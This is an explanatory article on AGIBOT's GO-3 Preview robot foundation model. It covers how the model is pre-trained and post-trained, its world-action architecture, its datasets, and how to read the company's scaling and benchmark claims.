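# AGIBOT's GO-3 Preview: how the robot foundation model is trained, how it learns at work, and how to judge its results

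## What AGIBOT released and what kind of model it is

GO-3 Preview is an AI model from AGIBOT (智元), a robot maker in Shanghai. It controls robot arms and hands to grip, move and place things, which roboticists call manipulation. Yao Maoqing, a co-founder and co-president of the company, presented it on 29 October 2026 at AGIBOT's Innovation Day in the Shanghai Expo Center.

*智元GO-3 Preview与Genie Master计划全面开源* (路, 2026) reported three claims about the model on the day AGIBOT made them. The company says GO-3 Preview learns at scale in three stages: pre-training, the first broad training on large and varied data; post-training, which makes it reliable on particular tasks before it goes to work; and learning after deployment from what the robots experience on the job. The company also says the model took first place that week on three benchmarks, which *刚刚，国产模型拿下三大榜单第一！年底全面开源* (网易, 2026), a longer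 report on the NetEase news portal, names as RoboDojo, RoboTwin and RoboColiseum. AGIBOT plans to open-source the model fully by the end of 2026.

AGIBOT released GO-3 Preview in October, although some readers will have seen it reported as November news. 东方财富网, a financial news site, published the notice *智元发布最新具身基座模型GO-3 Preview 将于2026年底开源* (2026) at 11:03 on the morning of 29 October. The confusion probably started with the English press release (AGIBOT, 2026), whose headline was about Worken, a proposed measure of how much productive work robots do. The subheading listed GO-3 Preview between a hardware platform and a conversation model, where few people skimming the news in English would have noticed it. Later notices in Chinese did not clear this up. 中财网's *智元GO-3模型发布 机器人商业化加速落地* (2026) appeared on 5 November and gives no launch date, so anyone who cites it is likely to copy its publication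 date instead.

### From camera images to movement

Suppose a shop tells a robot to take a bottle of green tea from a shelf and put it on the counter. The robot's joints respond only to motor commands, so a program has to turn the instruction and what the robot senses into movements. Roboticists call this program a "policy".

A policy runs in a loop. It receives the current camera images, the current positions of the robot's joints and the instruction. From these it computes a short sequence of commands, each of them a target for every joint and every gripper. The robot carries out some or all of the sequence, the cameras deliver new images, and the computation starts again. In symbols:

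$$(a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+k-1}) = \pi(o_t, q_t, \ell)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $o_t$ stands for the images at time $t$, $q_t$ for the joint positions and $\ell$ for the instruction. Each $a$ is one complete set of commands, and $k$ is the number of steps the policy plans ahead.

The AGIBOT G1, the robot behind the company's first model, shows how many numbers a policy has to produce. Team AgiBot-World (2025), in *AgiBot World Colosseo*, described it as having eight cameras and two arms with seven joints each, and recorded its images and joint positions 30 times a second. Excluding the waist and wheels, and counting one number for each gripper, a single command is 16 numbers, so one second of movement at that rate takes 480. The policy has to produce them accurately enough that the fingers close around the bottle rather than against it.

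The policy can correct errors as it goes. If the bottle turns when a finger touches it, the next images show the bottle in its new position, and the next sequence of actions can adjust for it. Small errors can still add up over a long task, and the policy can drift into situations that weren't in its training data.

A policy learns most of what it can do by copying people. A person steers the robot, for instance with a VR headset and hand controllers, while a computer records the images, the joint positions and the operator's movements. Training then adjusts the policy until its output matches what the operator did. The policy can also copy flaws in the recordings, such as pauses. When Team AgiBot-World tested a policy on real robots, the robots paused for a long time before moving. The people checking the recordings had already complained that they contained too much idle time, so the team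 cut the idle frames and changed its recording instructions.

### Three kinds of model

A shop could train a policy from scratch on its own shelves, but it would need a great many demonstrations. GO-3 Preview is an embodied foundation model, which is meant to spare the shop most of that work. Such a model is large, has learned from many robots, tasks and scenes, and serves as the common starting point for many policies. "Embodied" means that the model has a body to control.

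The usual design in recent years has been the vision-language-action model, or VLA. It is built around a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture, and it outputs robot actions. In the green tea example, the vision-language model has already seen many bottles and labels in its training data, so the robot's own demonstrations don't need to cover every brand. The weak spot is grounding, the step from words to movement. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* explains that models have long been better at language than at getting a robot to follow instructions.

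Another weakness of conventional VLAs bears more directly on GO-3 Preview. They go straight from the present scene to the next movement without explicitly estimating what the movement will do, which is a real problem on a full drinks shelf. 36氪's *部署态加速，智元要打通物理AI全链路* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, gives the example of a robot that reaches for a cup and knocks over whatever stands next to it.

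One answer is a world-action model, or WAM, a policy that also predicts how the scene will change and uses the prediction to choose its actions. For the green tea, it might predict an image of the gripper around the bottle with the neighbouring bottles still upright, and then work out which movement leads from the present image to that one. Roboticists call this second step inverse dynamics. The prediction can also be video, tracks of moving points, the states of objects or more abstract internal features, according to NVIDIA. A policy that acts on a wrong prediction will make the wrong movement, so the gain depends on how good the predictions are.

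GO-3 Preview is a world-action model. AGIBOT calls its architecture WRAM, for World Reasoning Action Model, and says it understands the task, predicts the future and generates the action in one system. 36氪 sums up the idea as "predict first, then act". Cosmos 3 takes a similar approach by handling text, images, video, audio and robot actions in a single model, and NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* presents it as a foundation for world-action models.

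### The company and the two models before this one

AGIBOT says it was founded in February 2023, and it delivered its 20,000th robot on 24 September 2026. CnTechPost's *Agibot unveils GO-2 model to bridge AI reasoning and robotic action* dates the 10,000th robot to around the start of April 2026, so the second 10,000 took about six months, compared with three years for the first. Peng Zhihui, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, said at the launch event that revenue in the first half of 2026 was close to 2 billion yuan.

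The production figure is poor evidence about GO-3 Preview because AGIBOT's robots do very different jobs. The 20,000th went to Chimelong Spaceship Park, where more than 300 of them support entertainment, education, visitor services and hospitality. Peng made a similar point in an interview reported by 36氪, saying that producing ten thousand robots is a victory for manufacturing, but that a victory for physical AI would take ten thousand robots at work. The most important robot for GO-3 Preview is the G2, which has two arms and moves on wheels. Since March 2026, G2 robots have been loading and unloading tablet computers at test stations in a factory of the electronics manufacturer Longcheer.

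GO stands for Genie Operator. The first model in the line, GO-1, came out in March 2025 and was designed to deal with a shortage of data. Videos of people doing things with their hands are plentiful, but they contain no motor commands for a robot to copy. GO-1 instead uses latent actions, which are compact codes for what changes between one moment of a video and a later one. A program can extract these codes whether the video shows a human hand or a mechanical one. AGIBOT called the framework ViLLA, for Vision-Language-Latent-Action. A vision-language model processes the scene and the instruction, a "latent planner" predicts the codes for what should happen next, and an "action expert" turns them into commands for the robot.

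Team AgiBot-World also measured how much the latent planner contributed. In their trials, GO-1 averaged 78, GO-1 without the planner averaged 66, and RDT, an earlier general-purpose policy, averaged 46. The 32% gain over RDT reported in the paper is the difference in points between 78 and 46. Only 12 of those points came from the planner, and the rest must have come from other differences between the two systems, including the training data.

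AGIBOT released GO-2 on 9 April 2026, the date of The Robot Report's *AGIBOT releases GO-2 foundation model for embodied AI* (2026). According to AGIBOT's *The Unity of Reasoning and Action*, a robot running GO-1 could make a sensible plan and then not follow it, because the part that controls the motors often bypassed the part that plans. GO-2 therefore plans in movements, first producing a rough sequence of intended actions, which AGIBOT calls an action chain-of-thought, and then refining it. A slow module does this planning, while a fast one follows the plan and keeps correcting it against new sensor readings. In training, AGIBOT gave the fast module plans that were only roughly right, so that it would learn to cope with imperfect ones.

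GO-2 plans what the arm will do, and GO-3 Preview also predicts what the scene will look like. In April, AGIBOT listed GO-2 as a ViLLA model and kept the label "World Action Model" for a separate product, GE-2. The company seems to have brought the World Action Model approach into its main line with GO-3 Preview.

### Success rate, score and zero-shot

AGIBOT's published results for GO-2 are useful practice for reading those for GO-3 Preview, because they include different measurements that look alike. GO-2 had an average success rate of 98.5% on LIBERO, a simulated test of manipulation tasks, and an average score of 47.4 on VLABench, which tests how well a policy handles unfamiliar categories and textures. Because one figure is a success rate and the other is a score on a different test, they don't show that GO-2 is twice as good at LIBERO as at VLABench.

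A success rate is the share of attempts that the robot completes in full. A score also gives credit for partial progress. Suppose the robot tries ten times to put the bottle of green tea on the counter. It succeeds six times, twice lifts the bottle but drops it, and twice misses it. The success rate is 60%. If the test gives half credit for lifting the bottle, the score is 70 out of 100. Different rules for partial credit would give a different score for the same ten attempts, so a score means little without the rules.

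"Zero-shot" is the term that needs the most care, because people use it for tests of varying strictness. Strictly, a zero-shot test uses a task for which the policy has had no demonstrations or practice. The green tea task would be zero-shot for a robot that has learned to take cans from a fridge but has never practised with bottles on a shelf. GO-2's "zero-shot success rate" of 86.6% comes from a weaker test, LIBERO-Plus, which gives the policy familiar LIBERO tasks with changes such as new lighting or camera angles. When AGIBOT reports zero-shot results for GO-3 Preview, readers need to know whether the object, the room, the robot or the whole task was new to the model.

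### GO-3 Preview, Genie Evolver and Genie Master

AGIBOT announced three products together, and reports often treat them as one. *从“惊艳演示”到“持续作业”* (张, 2026) gives the clearest account of what each product does. It covers a talk by Ren Guanghui, a vice president of AGIBOT's embodied AI research centre.

GO-3 Preview is the general base model. It takes images, joint positions and an instruction, and produces movements. It may handle the green tea task straight away, or it may succeed only seven times out of ten, which isn't reliable enough for a shop.

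Genie Evolver is the post-training system meant to close that gap. It combines simulation with real robots to make the policy more reliable at a given task. The changed policy handles this shelf and these bottles better than the general model did.

Genie Master is an agent framework, a layer of software above the policy, used when the robot is at work. Real orders involve more than a single bottle. For an order such as "Restock the drinks, then pack the hot food", Genie Master puts the steps in order, tracks which are done, checks that each one worked and resumes the job after an interruption. It also stores experience from the site for later use.

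The distinction matters for the claim that GO-3 Preview learns on the job, because a robot can improve in two ways. Genie Master can find a better order of steps while the policy that moves the arm stays the same, or AGIBOT can train the policy further on recordings from the site, which changes how the arm moves. 张 reports gains of both kinds. The best-known result, from a convenience shop in Shanghai, is for a G2 equipped with Genie Master, so it doesn't show how well the model would do alone.

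The idea of three stages is also older than the launch suggested. In April, AGIBOT described GO-2 as part of a loop of pre-training, post-training and data fed back from working robots, and called the result a "continuously evolving embodied system". The company had also published research on the later stages. Its research site lists SOP (January 2026), a method for post-training robots online in the real world, and Learning While Deploying (30 April), in which a fleet of robots feeds one shared policy.

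AGIBOT's names are easy to confuse. Besides Genie Evolver and Genie Master, there are Genie Sim, a simulation platform; Genie Envisioner, a world simulator; and Genie Studio, where customers develop and deploy their own models. None of these is GO-3 Preview. On what AGIBOT has promised to release, 路 mentions GO-3 Preview and Genie Master, but not Genie Evolver.

### What there is to go on

Most of what the public knows about GO-3 Preview comes from stage presentations. Several outlets published the same figures because their journalists wrote them down at these events, so the agreement between reports shows only that the reporters copied correctly. The same applies to broader claims, such as the one in 网易 that the robots can do hundreds of tasks out of the box and match or beat people at some of the difficult ones. Checking that claim would require knowing which tasks and people were involved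 and how many attempts were made. The leaderboards are a different kind of evidence because every entrant in a benchmark gets the same tasks and scoring, although much depends on who ran the tests and under what conditions.

No technical report or model page for GO-3 Preview seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The earlier models were better documented. GO-1 came with a paper on its design, data and trials, and AGIBOT says that CVPR and ACL, two leading conferences for computer vision and language research, accepted the core parts of GO-2. The GO-1 model took longer to come out than its paper. Team AgiBot-World announced in March 2025 that it would open up data, tools and models. OpenDriveLab's *Open-sourcing GO-1* (2025), which accompanied the model's release along with two technical reports, is dated 19 September, six months later. AGIBOT has allowed itself two months for GO-3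 Preview.

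## How GO-3 Preview is pre-trained

Pre-training produces the general model that all later stages start from. AGIBOT enlarged both the training data and the model at this stage, and 网易 describes WRAM as an architecture made for that purpose. AGIBOT has made public only the order in which WRAM works, the names of three parts and short descriptions of what they do. Published models with similar parts help fill in the missing details, though AGIBOT may have built its own differently.

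### From instruction to movement in WRAM

In the shop robot example, GO-3 Preview first combines camera images with the instruction to work out what the task is and what surrounds the robot. According to 36氪, the model then runs through several possible outcomes internally and acts on the most reliable one. In one outcome the gripper might close cleanly around the bottle of green tea, and in another push the neighbouring bottle off the shelf.

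A survey of the field, *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026), puts the design of a world-action model that plans before it acts into symbols:

$$p(o', a \mid o, \ell) = p(o' \mid o, \ell)\; p(a \mid o, o')$$

Here $o$ is the images so far, $o'$ the future images, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the actions. The factor $p(o' \mid o, \ell)$ is the visual plan, and $p(a \mid o, o')$ is the inverse dynamics, which maps predicted images to movements.

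The inverse dynamics step doesn't use the instruction, so in this pure form the predicted images have to contain all the information needed to move the arm. An image can't show some of that information. For example, a picture of fingers around a bottle doesn't show how hard they should squeeze.

Working models often give the action part more information. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes one such model, called A²-WLA. A vision-language model with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) interprets the task and the last six frames from each camera. A world model predicts features of the future scene. An action expert with about 300 million parameters takes in the current and predicted context, along with the state of the robot's body, and produces 50 steps of movement at a time. These parts are quite separate, but they count as one system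 because the developers train them together. WRAM probably has a similar division, since AGIBOT names an encoder and a planner, but the company has not given their sizes.

Choosing among several outcomes also requires a way to rank them. A²-WLA has a small extra output that estimates progress through the task at every step. *GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that pairs prediction with evaluation. Either approach could work for GO-3 Preview. But 36氪 may have made a loose description from the stage sound more exact than it was, and the model may make only one prediction. It would then have no alternatives to compare, so on a crowded shelf it would lose much of the benefit that 36氪 describes.

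### CoAE, the encoder

A camera image contains far more numbers than a policy can use, so an encoder compresses it first. What the encoder keeps depends on how the developers trained it. An encoder trained to match images with captions will preserve the fact that a green bottle is on a shelf, but may lose the two-centimetre gap between the gripper and the cap. One trained to rebuild the image exactly will use much of its capacity on details such as the print on the label.

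Predicting the future makes this problem worse. Two frames taken a fraction of a second apart look almost the same, so a model can get a low error by predicting that nothing will change. That prediction misses the few pixels around the fingers that do change, which are the ones the robot needs.

AGIBOT built CoAE, a visual encoder for control, to deal with this. 网易 reports that it captures the position and shape of objects and the relations between them, and that both the prediction and the actions are based on its output. AGIBOT has not made its training method public. Judging only by its name, CoAE may be an autoencoder (usually abbreviated "AE"), a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, with an extra training goal tied to the robot's movements.

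Other recent models connect images and movement differently. *Event-Aligned Visual Action Reasoning for World Action Models* (2026) compresses video with an existing autoencoder, then matches each compressed frame to a group of actions. A²-WLA predicts features of the scene and compresses those for its action expert. If CoAE works as AGIBOT describes, it makes the connection earlier, in the encoder itself. To show that this helps, AGIBOT would have to train the same model with an ordinary encoder and compare the two, much as it once tested GO-1 without its planner.

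### SVP, the planner, and the cost of looking ahead

A policy that predicts the scene before every movement has to do so many times a minute, and most methods for generating video are slow. They start from random noise and remove it in small steps:

$$z_{s+\Delta} = z_s + \Delta\, v(z_s, s)$$

Here $z_s$ is the unfinished prediction at stage $s$, where $s$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished). The network computes $v$, the direction in which the prediction should change, and $\Delta$ is the size of the step. With steps of 0.1, finishing the prediction takes ten passes through the network.

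*Kairos* (2026) argues that models which generate full images of the future before working out the actions are too slow for fast closed-loop control. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes DreamZero, a video generator with 14 billion parameters. After a good deal of optimization, it controls a robot at 7 Hz, or one update every 143 milliseconds. A robot that takes 30 commands a second would carry out about four between updates, which is probably fine for reaching towards a shelf but rather slow for reacting to a bottle that has begun to tip.

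Developers accept this drawback because a model that predicts scenes can learn directly from video without motor commands. With only 10 to 20 minutes of video of other robots or people, DreamZero's performance on unseen tasks rose by more than 42% in relative terms.

SVP, the single-step visual planner, generates the complete future in one step, according to 网易. In the formula, that means setting $\Delta$ to 1 and running the network once. Doing this accurately is difficult because, when starting from pure noise, the standard training method teaches the network to predict the average of all the futures that fit the current view. If the gripper could approach the bottle from the left or the right, the average is a blur of both. Developers can get around this by training a one-step model to reproduce what a many-step model generates, which *Kairos* mentions as one way to speed up control. It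 is unknown whether AGIBOT trains SVP this way.

The prediction may not have to be a sharp picture, though. *RynnUnify* (2026) describes a model that performs a single denoising step, makes one further pass through the network, and then gives the action part the internal features from all 36 layers. AGIBOT has also used one-step prediction. According to a company press release carried by Mammoth Times (2025), its world simulator, Genie Envisioner, used a single step to update its video prediction five times a second and updated its actions 30 times a second. SVP looks like a continuation of that work.

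The similarly named method in *1Step-WAM* (2026) generates actions in one step. The paper found that the path from noise to finished actions is almost straight, so the first direction the network computes is nearly right for the whole path, and a small correction removes most of the remaining error. Generating actions this way made three existing models between 6 and 25 times faster while largely preserving their success rates. Future scenes are harder to generate in one step because a whole scene can develop in many more ways than the next second of arm movement, so the same results may not hold for SVP.

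Another option is to predict only during training. The model learns to forecast video, which teaches it how objects move, and then skips the forecast when it controls a robot. DYNA-2, a world-action model that Dyna Robotics (2026) announced in August, works this way, so forecasting doesn't slow its reactions, but it can't compare outcomes before it moves. Engineers can instead keep the forecast and hide the delay by computing the next prediction while the arm is still carrying out the current actions, but that prediction starts from an outdated image.

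AGIBOT's "predict first, then act" only makes sense if GO-3 Preview predicts while it works, and a one-step planner is a reasonable way to limit the computation this takes. If the model does compare several outcomes, limiting computation matters even more, because each outcome needs its own prediction. How far ahead the "complete future" extends is also unclear. *Event-Aligned Visual Action Reasoning for World Action Models* divides its predictions by what the robot is doing to the objects rather than by the timing of the demonstration. The most useful evidence about SVP would be a comparison of GO-3 Preview's success rate and time per update with and without it.

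### KASO, the selective part of training

KASO stands for knowledge-aligned selective optimization. The name suggests that it addresses a common problem in adapting large models. Robot recordings cover far fewer things than the images a vision-language model learned from, and training on the recordings changes the parameters that store what the model learned from those images. The robot can then lose some of that knowledge and, for example, bring the wrong bottle even though it grips well.

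"Selective" could mean that AGIBOT updates only some of the parameters, or that it uses only some of the data to update them. Either method would protect what the model has already learned. AGIBOT has not published the rule it uses.

*1Step-WAM* offers some indirect support for changing only a small part of a model. It trains about 13.4 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a large model, and the robots still succeed nearly as often as before. Its aim was speed, so we can't conclude much about whether the models kept their general knowledge. A²-WLA tries to preserve that knowledge differently, by including language about robot tasks in the training alongside the actions.

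The event-aligned method also selects, by predicting which of the generated actions are worth executing, but it does so while the robot is working. "Optimization" normally refers to training, so KASO is probably a different method. A buyer could test for KASO's intended effect quite easily by asking the robot for objects that appear in none of its robot data but that any vision-language model would recognise.

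### AGIBOT WORLD 2026

网易 says AGIBOT WORLD 2026 supports this pre-training and calls it a real-robot dataset on the scale of a million, but doesn't give the unit. *AgiBot World Colosseo* reports that the earlier AgiBot World dataset had over a million trajectories, or recorded runs of a task, from 217 tasks in five kinds of setting. The press release in Mammoth Times puts a version of that dataset at about 3,000 hours, or about 11 seconds per recording, so a million recordings can be a modest amount of robot time.

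The part that AGIBOT has published is even smaller. AGIBOT said it would release the dataset in five phases, each for a different line of research, and that the first phase, for learning from demonstrations, contained "hundreds of hours". In September, AGIBOT (2026) released a later phase for reinforcement learning. AGIBOT says GO-2 had already used tens of thousands of hours of data. GO-3 Preview therefore almost certainly learned from much more data than outsiders can download, but the company has not given a total.

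How AGIBOT collected the recordings is better documented. They come from G2 robots in shops and other commercial spaces, in homes and in everyday settings, with the first phase mostly from commercial and service environments. The operators decided what to do as the situation developed, which AGIBOT calls free-form collection. The objects, their starting positions and the order of steps therefore vary more than in the scripted demonstrations that make up many datasets, where an operator repeats the same task in the same way. This variety should help with unfamiliar tasks, but it is also harder for a model to learn from people who solve the same problem in different ways.

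The operators saw the scene from the robot's point of view. This matters for training because an operator standing beside the robot could look behind a bottle and act on what is there, and the recording would then show a movement that the robot's own camera images don't explain. AGIBOT also recorded contact forces, touch, depth and the state of every joint, and had the operators control arms, waist and hands together. If GO-3 Preview uses the force readings, they could supply some of what a predicted image leaves out, such as how tightly to hold the bottle. But the public descriptions of WRAM mention only cameras and instructions as inputs to its decision.

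AGIBOT labelled each recording in the first phase at several levels, from a description of the task down to single skills such as "pull" or "place", and marked the objects in the images. It also kept and labelled moments when something went wrong and the operator recovered, so that a policy can learn to recover from errors. AGIBOT built a simulated version of each real environment and released the simulation data too.

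AGIBOT thinks the field needs far more of this kind of data. 董, in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！智元姚卯青：先跨过数据、表征与闭环“三堵墙”*, reports that Yao Maoqing told a forum in Shanghai on 19 July 2026 that the industry might need about 100 million hours. With that much, he expected robots to reach a basic success rate of 70 to 80% on common tasks without special preparation. Yao is well informed, but he also chairs and runs 觅蜂科技, a company that came out of AGIBOT and sells data for physical AI.

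Others at the forum put less weight on the volume of data. Ren Zhiyi of the American robotics company Physical Intelligence said that a model also needs context about its data, including how good each recording is and where the mistakes are. The error labels in AGIBOT WORLD 2026 provide similar information. Xu Danfei of Georgia Tech reported signs of a scaling law in some complex tasks after collecting about 20,000 hours of first-person video, but said that such video can't replace recordings from robots. Gasgoo's *Embodied AI Faces More Than Just a Data Shortage* (2026), which covered discussions at the same conference, describes a growing belief among practitioners that the data shortage is only the most superficial of the field's problems.

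### The two scaling experiments

AGIBOT's main evidence for its pre-training comes from two experiments that Ren Guanghui presented at the launch. Both used 100 tasks from 20 kinds of skill, and 张 reports the results as average zero-shot success rates. When AGIBOT increased the training data, success rose from 13.4% to 56.4%. When it made the model larger, success rose from 56.2% to 73.2%.

Failure rates are also useful here, because someone has to deal with each failure. More data reduced the failure rate from 86.6% to 43.6%, or by about half. The larger model reduced it from 43.8% to 26.8%, or by 39%. The data experiment's lead is much smaller by this measure than in percentage points of success, where it gained 43 points and the larger model gained 17. Neither comparison shows whether AGIBOT should spend more on data or on a bigger model, since the company hasn't said how much it increased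 either.

The final result of the data experiment and the starting result of the model experiment differ by only 0.2 points. It is plausible but unconfirmed that AGIBOT retested the model it had trained on the most data and then compared it with a larger one. If so, the second gain builds on the first, and failures fell from 86.6% to 26.8% across the two experiments.

If AGIBOT gave each task the same number of attempts and counted only complete successes, it must have made at least five attempts per task, because no smaller number produces all four success rates. One attempt at each of the 100 tasks, for example, would give only whole-number percentages. Five per task would mean 500 attempts for each model, and the difference between 56.4% and 56.2% would be a single attempt. Chance would then shift a result by around four points in either direction, far less than the gains of 43 and 17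 points, so the improvements are very likely real for these 100 tasks.

A robot could average 73.2% by succeeding about three times in four at every task, or by being almost perfect at 73 tasks and almost always failing at the rest. The second robot would be much more useful to a shop whose tasks were among the 73. AGIBOT would have to publish results for each task to show which one GO-3 Preview resembles.

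### Why endpoints don't make a scaling law

张 reports that the experiments mean physical intelligence is beginning to show verifiable scaling regularities. A scaling law is a formula that relates performance to the amount of data, the size of the model or the computing power used in training. Its value lies in prediction, because a company that knows the formula can estimate what the next increase will bring before paying for it. The usual form is a power law. For the failure rate $F$ and the hours of data $D$, it would be

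$$F(D) = A\,D^{-\alpha}$$

where $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. Every tenfold increase in data then divides the failures by the same number, and the results lie on a straight line if both axes are logarithmic.

AGIBOT's two endpoints aren't enough to test the formula, because a straight line fits any two points. Without knowing the hours of data used, we can't calculate the constants either. If AGIBOT used ten times as much data in the larger run, $\alpha$ is about 0.30, and halving the failures again would take another tenfold increase, which would be a sensible investment. If it used a thousand times as much, $\alpha$ is about 0.10, and the next halving would take another thousandfold increase, which might be impossible.

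Measurements between AGIBOT's endpoints would show the shape of the curve. A power law gives a success rate of about 38% at the halfway point on a logarithmic scale. A measured value of 55% there would mean that the gains had almost stopped by the end, while 15% would mean that nearly all of them came late. The investment case differs in each situation, even though the endpoints are the same.

In the DYNA-2 study, Dyna Robotics measured the steps in between by training its model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours of first-person human video. It drew the smaller sets from the larger ones and kept the same mix of sources, so the sets differed only in size. topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* gives the total scores on 14 tasks after some further training on robot data. The last column below comes from a power law fitted to only the first and last results,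 using the score's distance from 100% in place of the failure rate.

| Hours of human video | Score | Score predicted from the endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 33% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 44% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% | 53% |

The endpoints predict the middle fairly well here, although nobody could have known that without measuring it. Results on single tasks are far less regular. On a task called Lockbox Key Turning, the model scored 0% with every amount of data up to 100,000 hours and 90% with a million. If that task is one of the 14 and all of them count equally, it accounts for more than 6 of the last 8 points. Dyna Robotics' announcement says that performance improves "smoothly and predictably" with every added hour. That may be true of the average, but it doesn't help a customer who needs the model to do one particular task.

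Dyna also tested the model on recordings held back from training, where its prediction error fell by only about 4% for each tenfold increase in data. A small change in prediction error can evidently accompany a large change in what a robot manages to do. AGIBOT would need to report both prediction error, which is easier to extrapolate, and task performance, which is what customers pay for.

The comparison between the companies is limited because Dyna used human video while AGIBOT's dataset comes from robots. The 14 tasks also weren't zero-shot, since the model was first trained further on robot data. AGIBOT could still copy the design by keeping the mix of data fixed as the amount grows. If its larger dataset also contained more tasks resembling the 100 in the test, both better coverage and greater volume would have raised success, and only a fixed mix can separate the two effects.

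The number of parameters is missing from the model experiment. A larger model takes longer to compute each update unless the robot carries a faster computer, so the gain from 56.2% to 73.2% may come with a loss of the speed that SVP is meant to provide. At the July forum, Zhang Zhengyou, Tencent's chief scientist, doubted that a single model of 3 or 4 billion parameters could solve every problem. It is unknown whether GO-3 Preview is larger or smaller than that.

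How new the 100 tasks were may matter most. In July Yao, AGIBOT's co-president, thought the industry might need 100 million hours of data to reach 70 to 80% on common tasks. In October AGIBOT reported 73.2%, and nothing suggests that it had collected nearly that much data. The more likely explanation is that the 100 tasks were easier than the open-ended requests Yao had in mind, or closer to what the model had already seen in training. But AGIBOT may have found a way to reach that level with far less data than he expected.

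## How a task is made reliable in post-training

The larger model in AGIBOT's scaling experiments averaged a 73.2% success rate on tasks it hadn't practised. At that rate, a robot loading 1,000 tablets a day would leave 268 for a person to sort out. 董 reports that in July Yao Maoqing gave the success rate on an electronics production line as 99.99%, or one failure every ten days at the same pace. Post-training has to close that gap separately for each task.

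Long tasks widen the gap. If a job has nine steps and the robot gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes the job only 63% of the time. To finish 99% of jobs, it must get each step right about 99.9% of the time. According to 张, Yao says that a demonstration tests the upper limit of a single skill, while productive work tests the lower limit of the whole system.

### Why more copying isn't enough

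Recording more people doing the task helps only up to a point. A skilled operator rarely jams a plug into a socket at an angle, so the recordings rarely show how to recover from that position. AGIBOT keeps some operators' mistakes in its data, but a policy also makes mistakes that no person would make.

A rough calculation shows how much recovery matters. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance, at each step, that the robot ends up in a situation its training didn't cover, and let $T$ be the number of steps. If it can't get back, it spends on average about

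$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon\,T^2$$

steps off course. If it can get back within $r$ steps, the figure is about $\varepsilon\,T\,r$. Take a 30-second task with 30 commands a second, so that $T$ is 900, and let $\varepsilon$ be one in 10,000. The robot that can't recover spends about 40 steps off course on average, and one that recovers within a second spends fewer than 3. Enough extra demonstrations to halve $\varepsilon$ would only bring the 40 down to 20.

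### The procedure, step by step

Post-training usually still begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies demonstrations, this time of the particular task. AGIBOT's *Genie Studio*, the page for its development platform, advertises up to 1,000 recordings a day from one machine. Over an eight-hour shift, that leaves 29 seconds per recording, including the time to put everything back, so the figure can only apply to short tasks.

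Next the policy tries the task itself. Each recorded attempt is a rollout, whether or not it succeeds. Even failed rollouts are useful because they contain the situations that this policy gets into.

When an attempt goes wrong, an operator can take over and steer the robot out of trouble. The computer records what the policy did before the takeover, when the operator stepped in and what the operator did next. *Genie Centurion* (2025) describes AGIBOT's version, in which the system first moves the robot back to an earlier state and the operator then demonstrates the correction from there. A module that predicts success alerts the operator when a robot needs help, so one person can look after several robots. In the paper's experiments, this method gave success rates up to 40% higher than other ways of collecting data, and it matched their performance with less than half the data. The saving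 in data is probably the more useful result for a factory, because it has to pay the operators.

Training on corrections still teaches the robot to copy people, and a person has to make each correction. Reinforcement learning also uses attempts that nobody corrected. It makes the robot more likely to repeat actions that worked and less likely to repeat those that didn't. On a real robot, a reward model judges each attempt. This separate network uses the camera images to estimate how much of the task is done, for instance from 0 for not started to 1 for done.

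One simple form of reinforcement learning is weighted copying:

$$L = -\sum_t w_t \,\log \pi(a_t \mid o_t, q_t, \ell), \qquad w_t = e^{A_t/\beta}$$

Training minimizes $L$. If every $w_t$ is 1, this is ordinary copying. $A_t$ is the progress that followed an action minus the progress the robot usually makes from that position, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this difference counts. The method can only favour actions that appear in the recordings, so the rollouts need some variety. AGIBOT hasn't published the algorithm that Genie Evolver uses.

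The task is then tested again from new starting positions, with something other than the reward model judging the results. At the usual 95% confidence, 30 attempts without a failure show only that the success rate is at least about 90%, and showing 99.99% takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure. According to 钛媒体's *智元发布具身智能作业平台Genie Studio 2.0*, AGIBOT says its platform can take a new workplace from nothing to a validated deployment in as little as seven days. A single robot making 1,000 attempts a day would complete at most 7,000 in that time, too few to establish 99.99%. Tests also need to cover more than success rate, since 张 reports that AGIBOT's projects have to meet agreed targets for cycle time, quality and stability.

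### What a failed cable insertion teaches

AGIBOT has released data for these middle steps. 紫牛新闻's *智元开源AGIBOT WORLD 2026第三期* (2026) reported the release on 31 August. The first batch contains 11,430 recordings from real robots on 14 kinds of task, including plugging in a network cable and unlocking a door with a key. AGIBOT counts 1,024 successful and 1,369 failed rollouts, so the other 9,037 recordings must be demonstrations by people and attempts that a person corrected. The 43% success rate among the rollouts is weak evidence of any model's ability, because AGIBOT may have deliberately picked failures, which a reward model needs in large numbers.

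The labels are the valuable part of the dataset. People marked 98,159 subtasks, an average of between eight and nine per recording, and noted whether the robot completed each one. They also marked 26,493 disturbances, 5,795 errors and 10,684 human interventions. According to the format description on Hugging Face, which hosts the data, every subtask has a first and last frame and an instruction in plain language. An error label has fields for the cause and for whether the robot could still recover. The licence allows only non-commercial use, so a factory can study the data but would need AGIBOT's permission to build a product with it.

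Here is how such labels could describe a cable insertion that goes wrong. The times and the progress values are invented for illustration.

| Seconds | What happens | Label | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | The robot picks up the cable | Subtask completed | 0 to 0.3 |
| 7–16 | It brings the plug to the socket | Subtask completed | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 16–18 | It pushes with the plug tilted | Error, recoverable | 0.7 to 0.5 |
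| 18–22 | An operator pulls back, straightens the plug and pushes it in | Intervention, then success | 0.5 to 1 |

The detailed labels separate the good pick-up from the tilted push. If training used only the final result, the tilted push would get as much credit as everything else, because the cable ended up in the socket. If someone recorded the attempt as a failure instead, the good pick-up would get the blame. From many recordings like this one, the reward model learns that a tilted plug at the socket means less progress than a straight one, and it can then rate new attempts that nobody has labelled.

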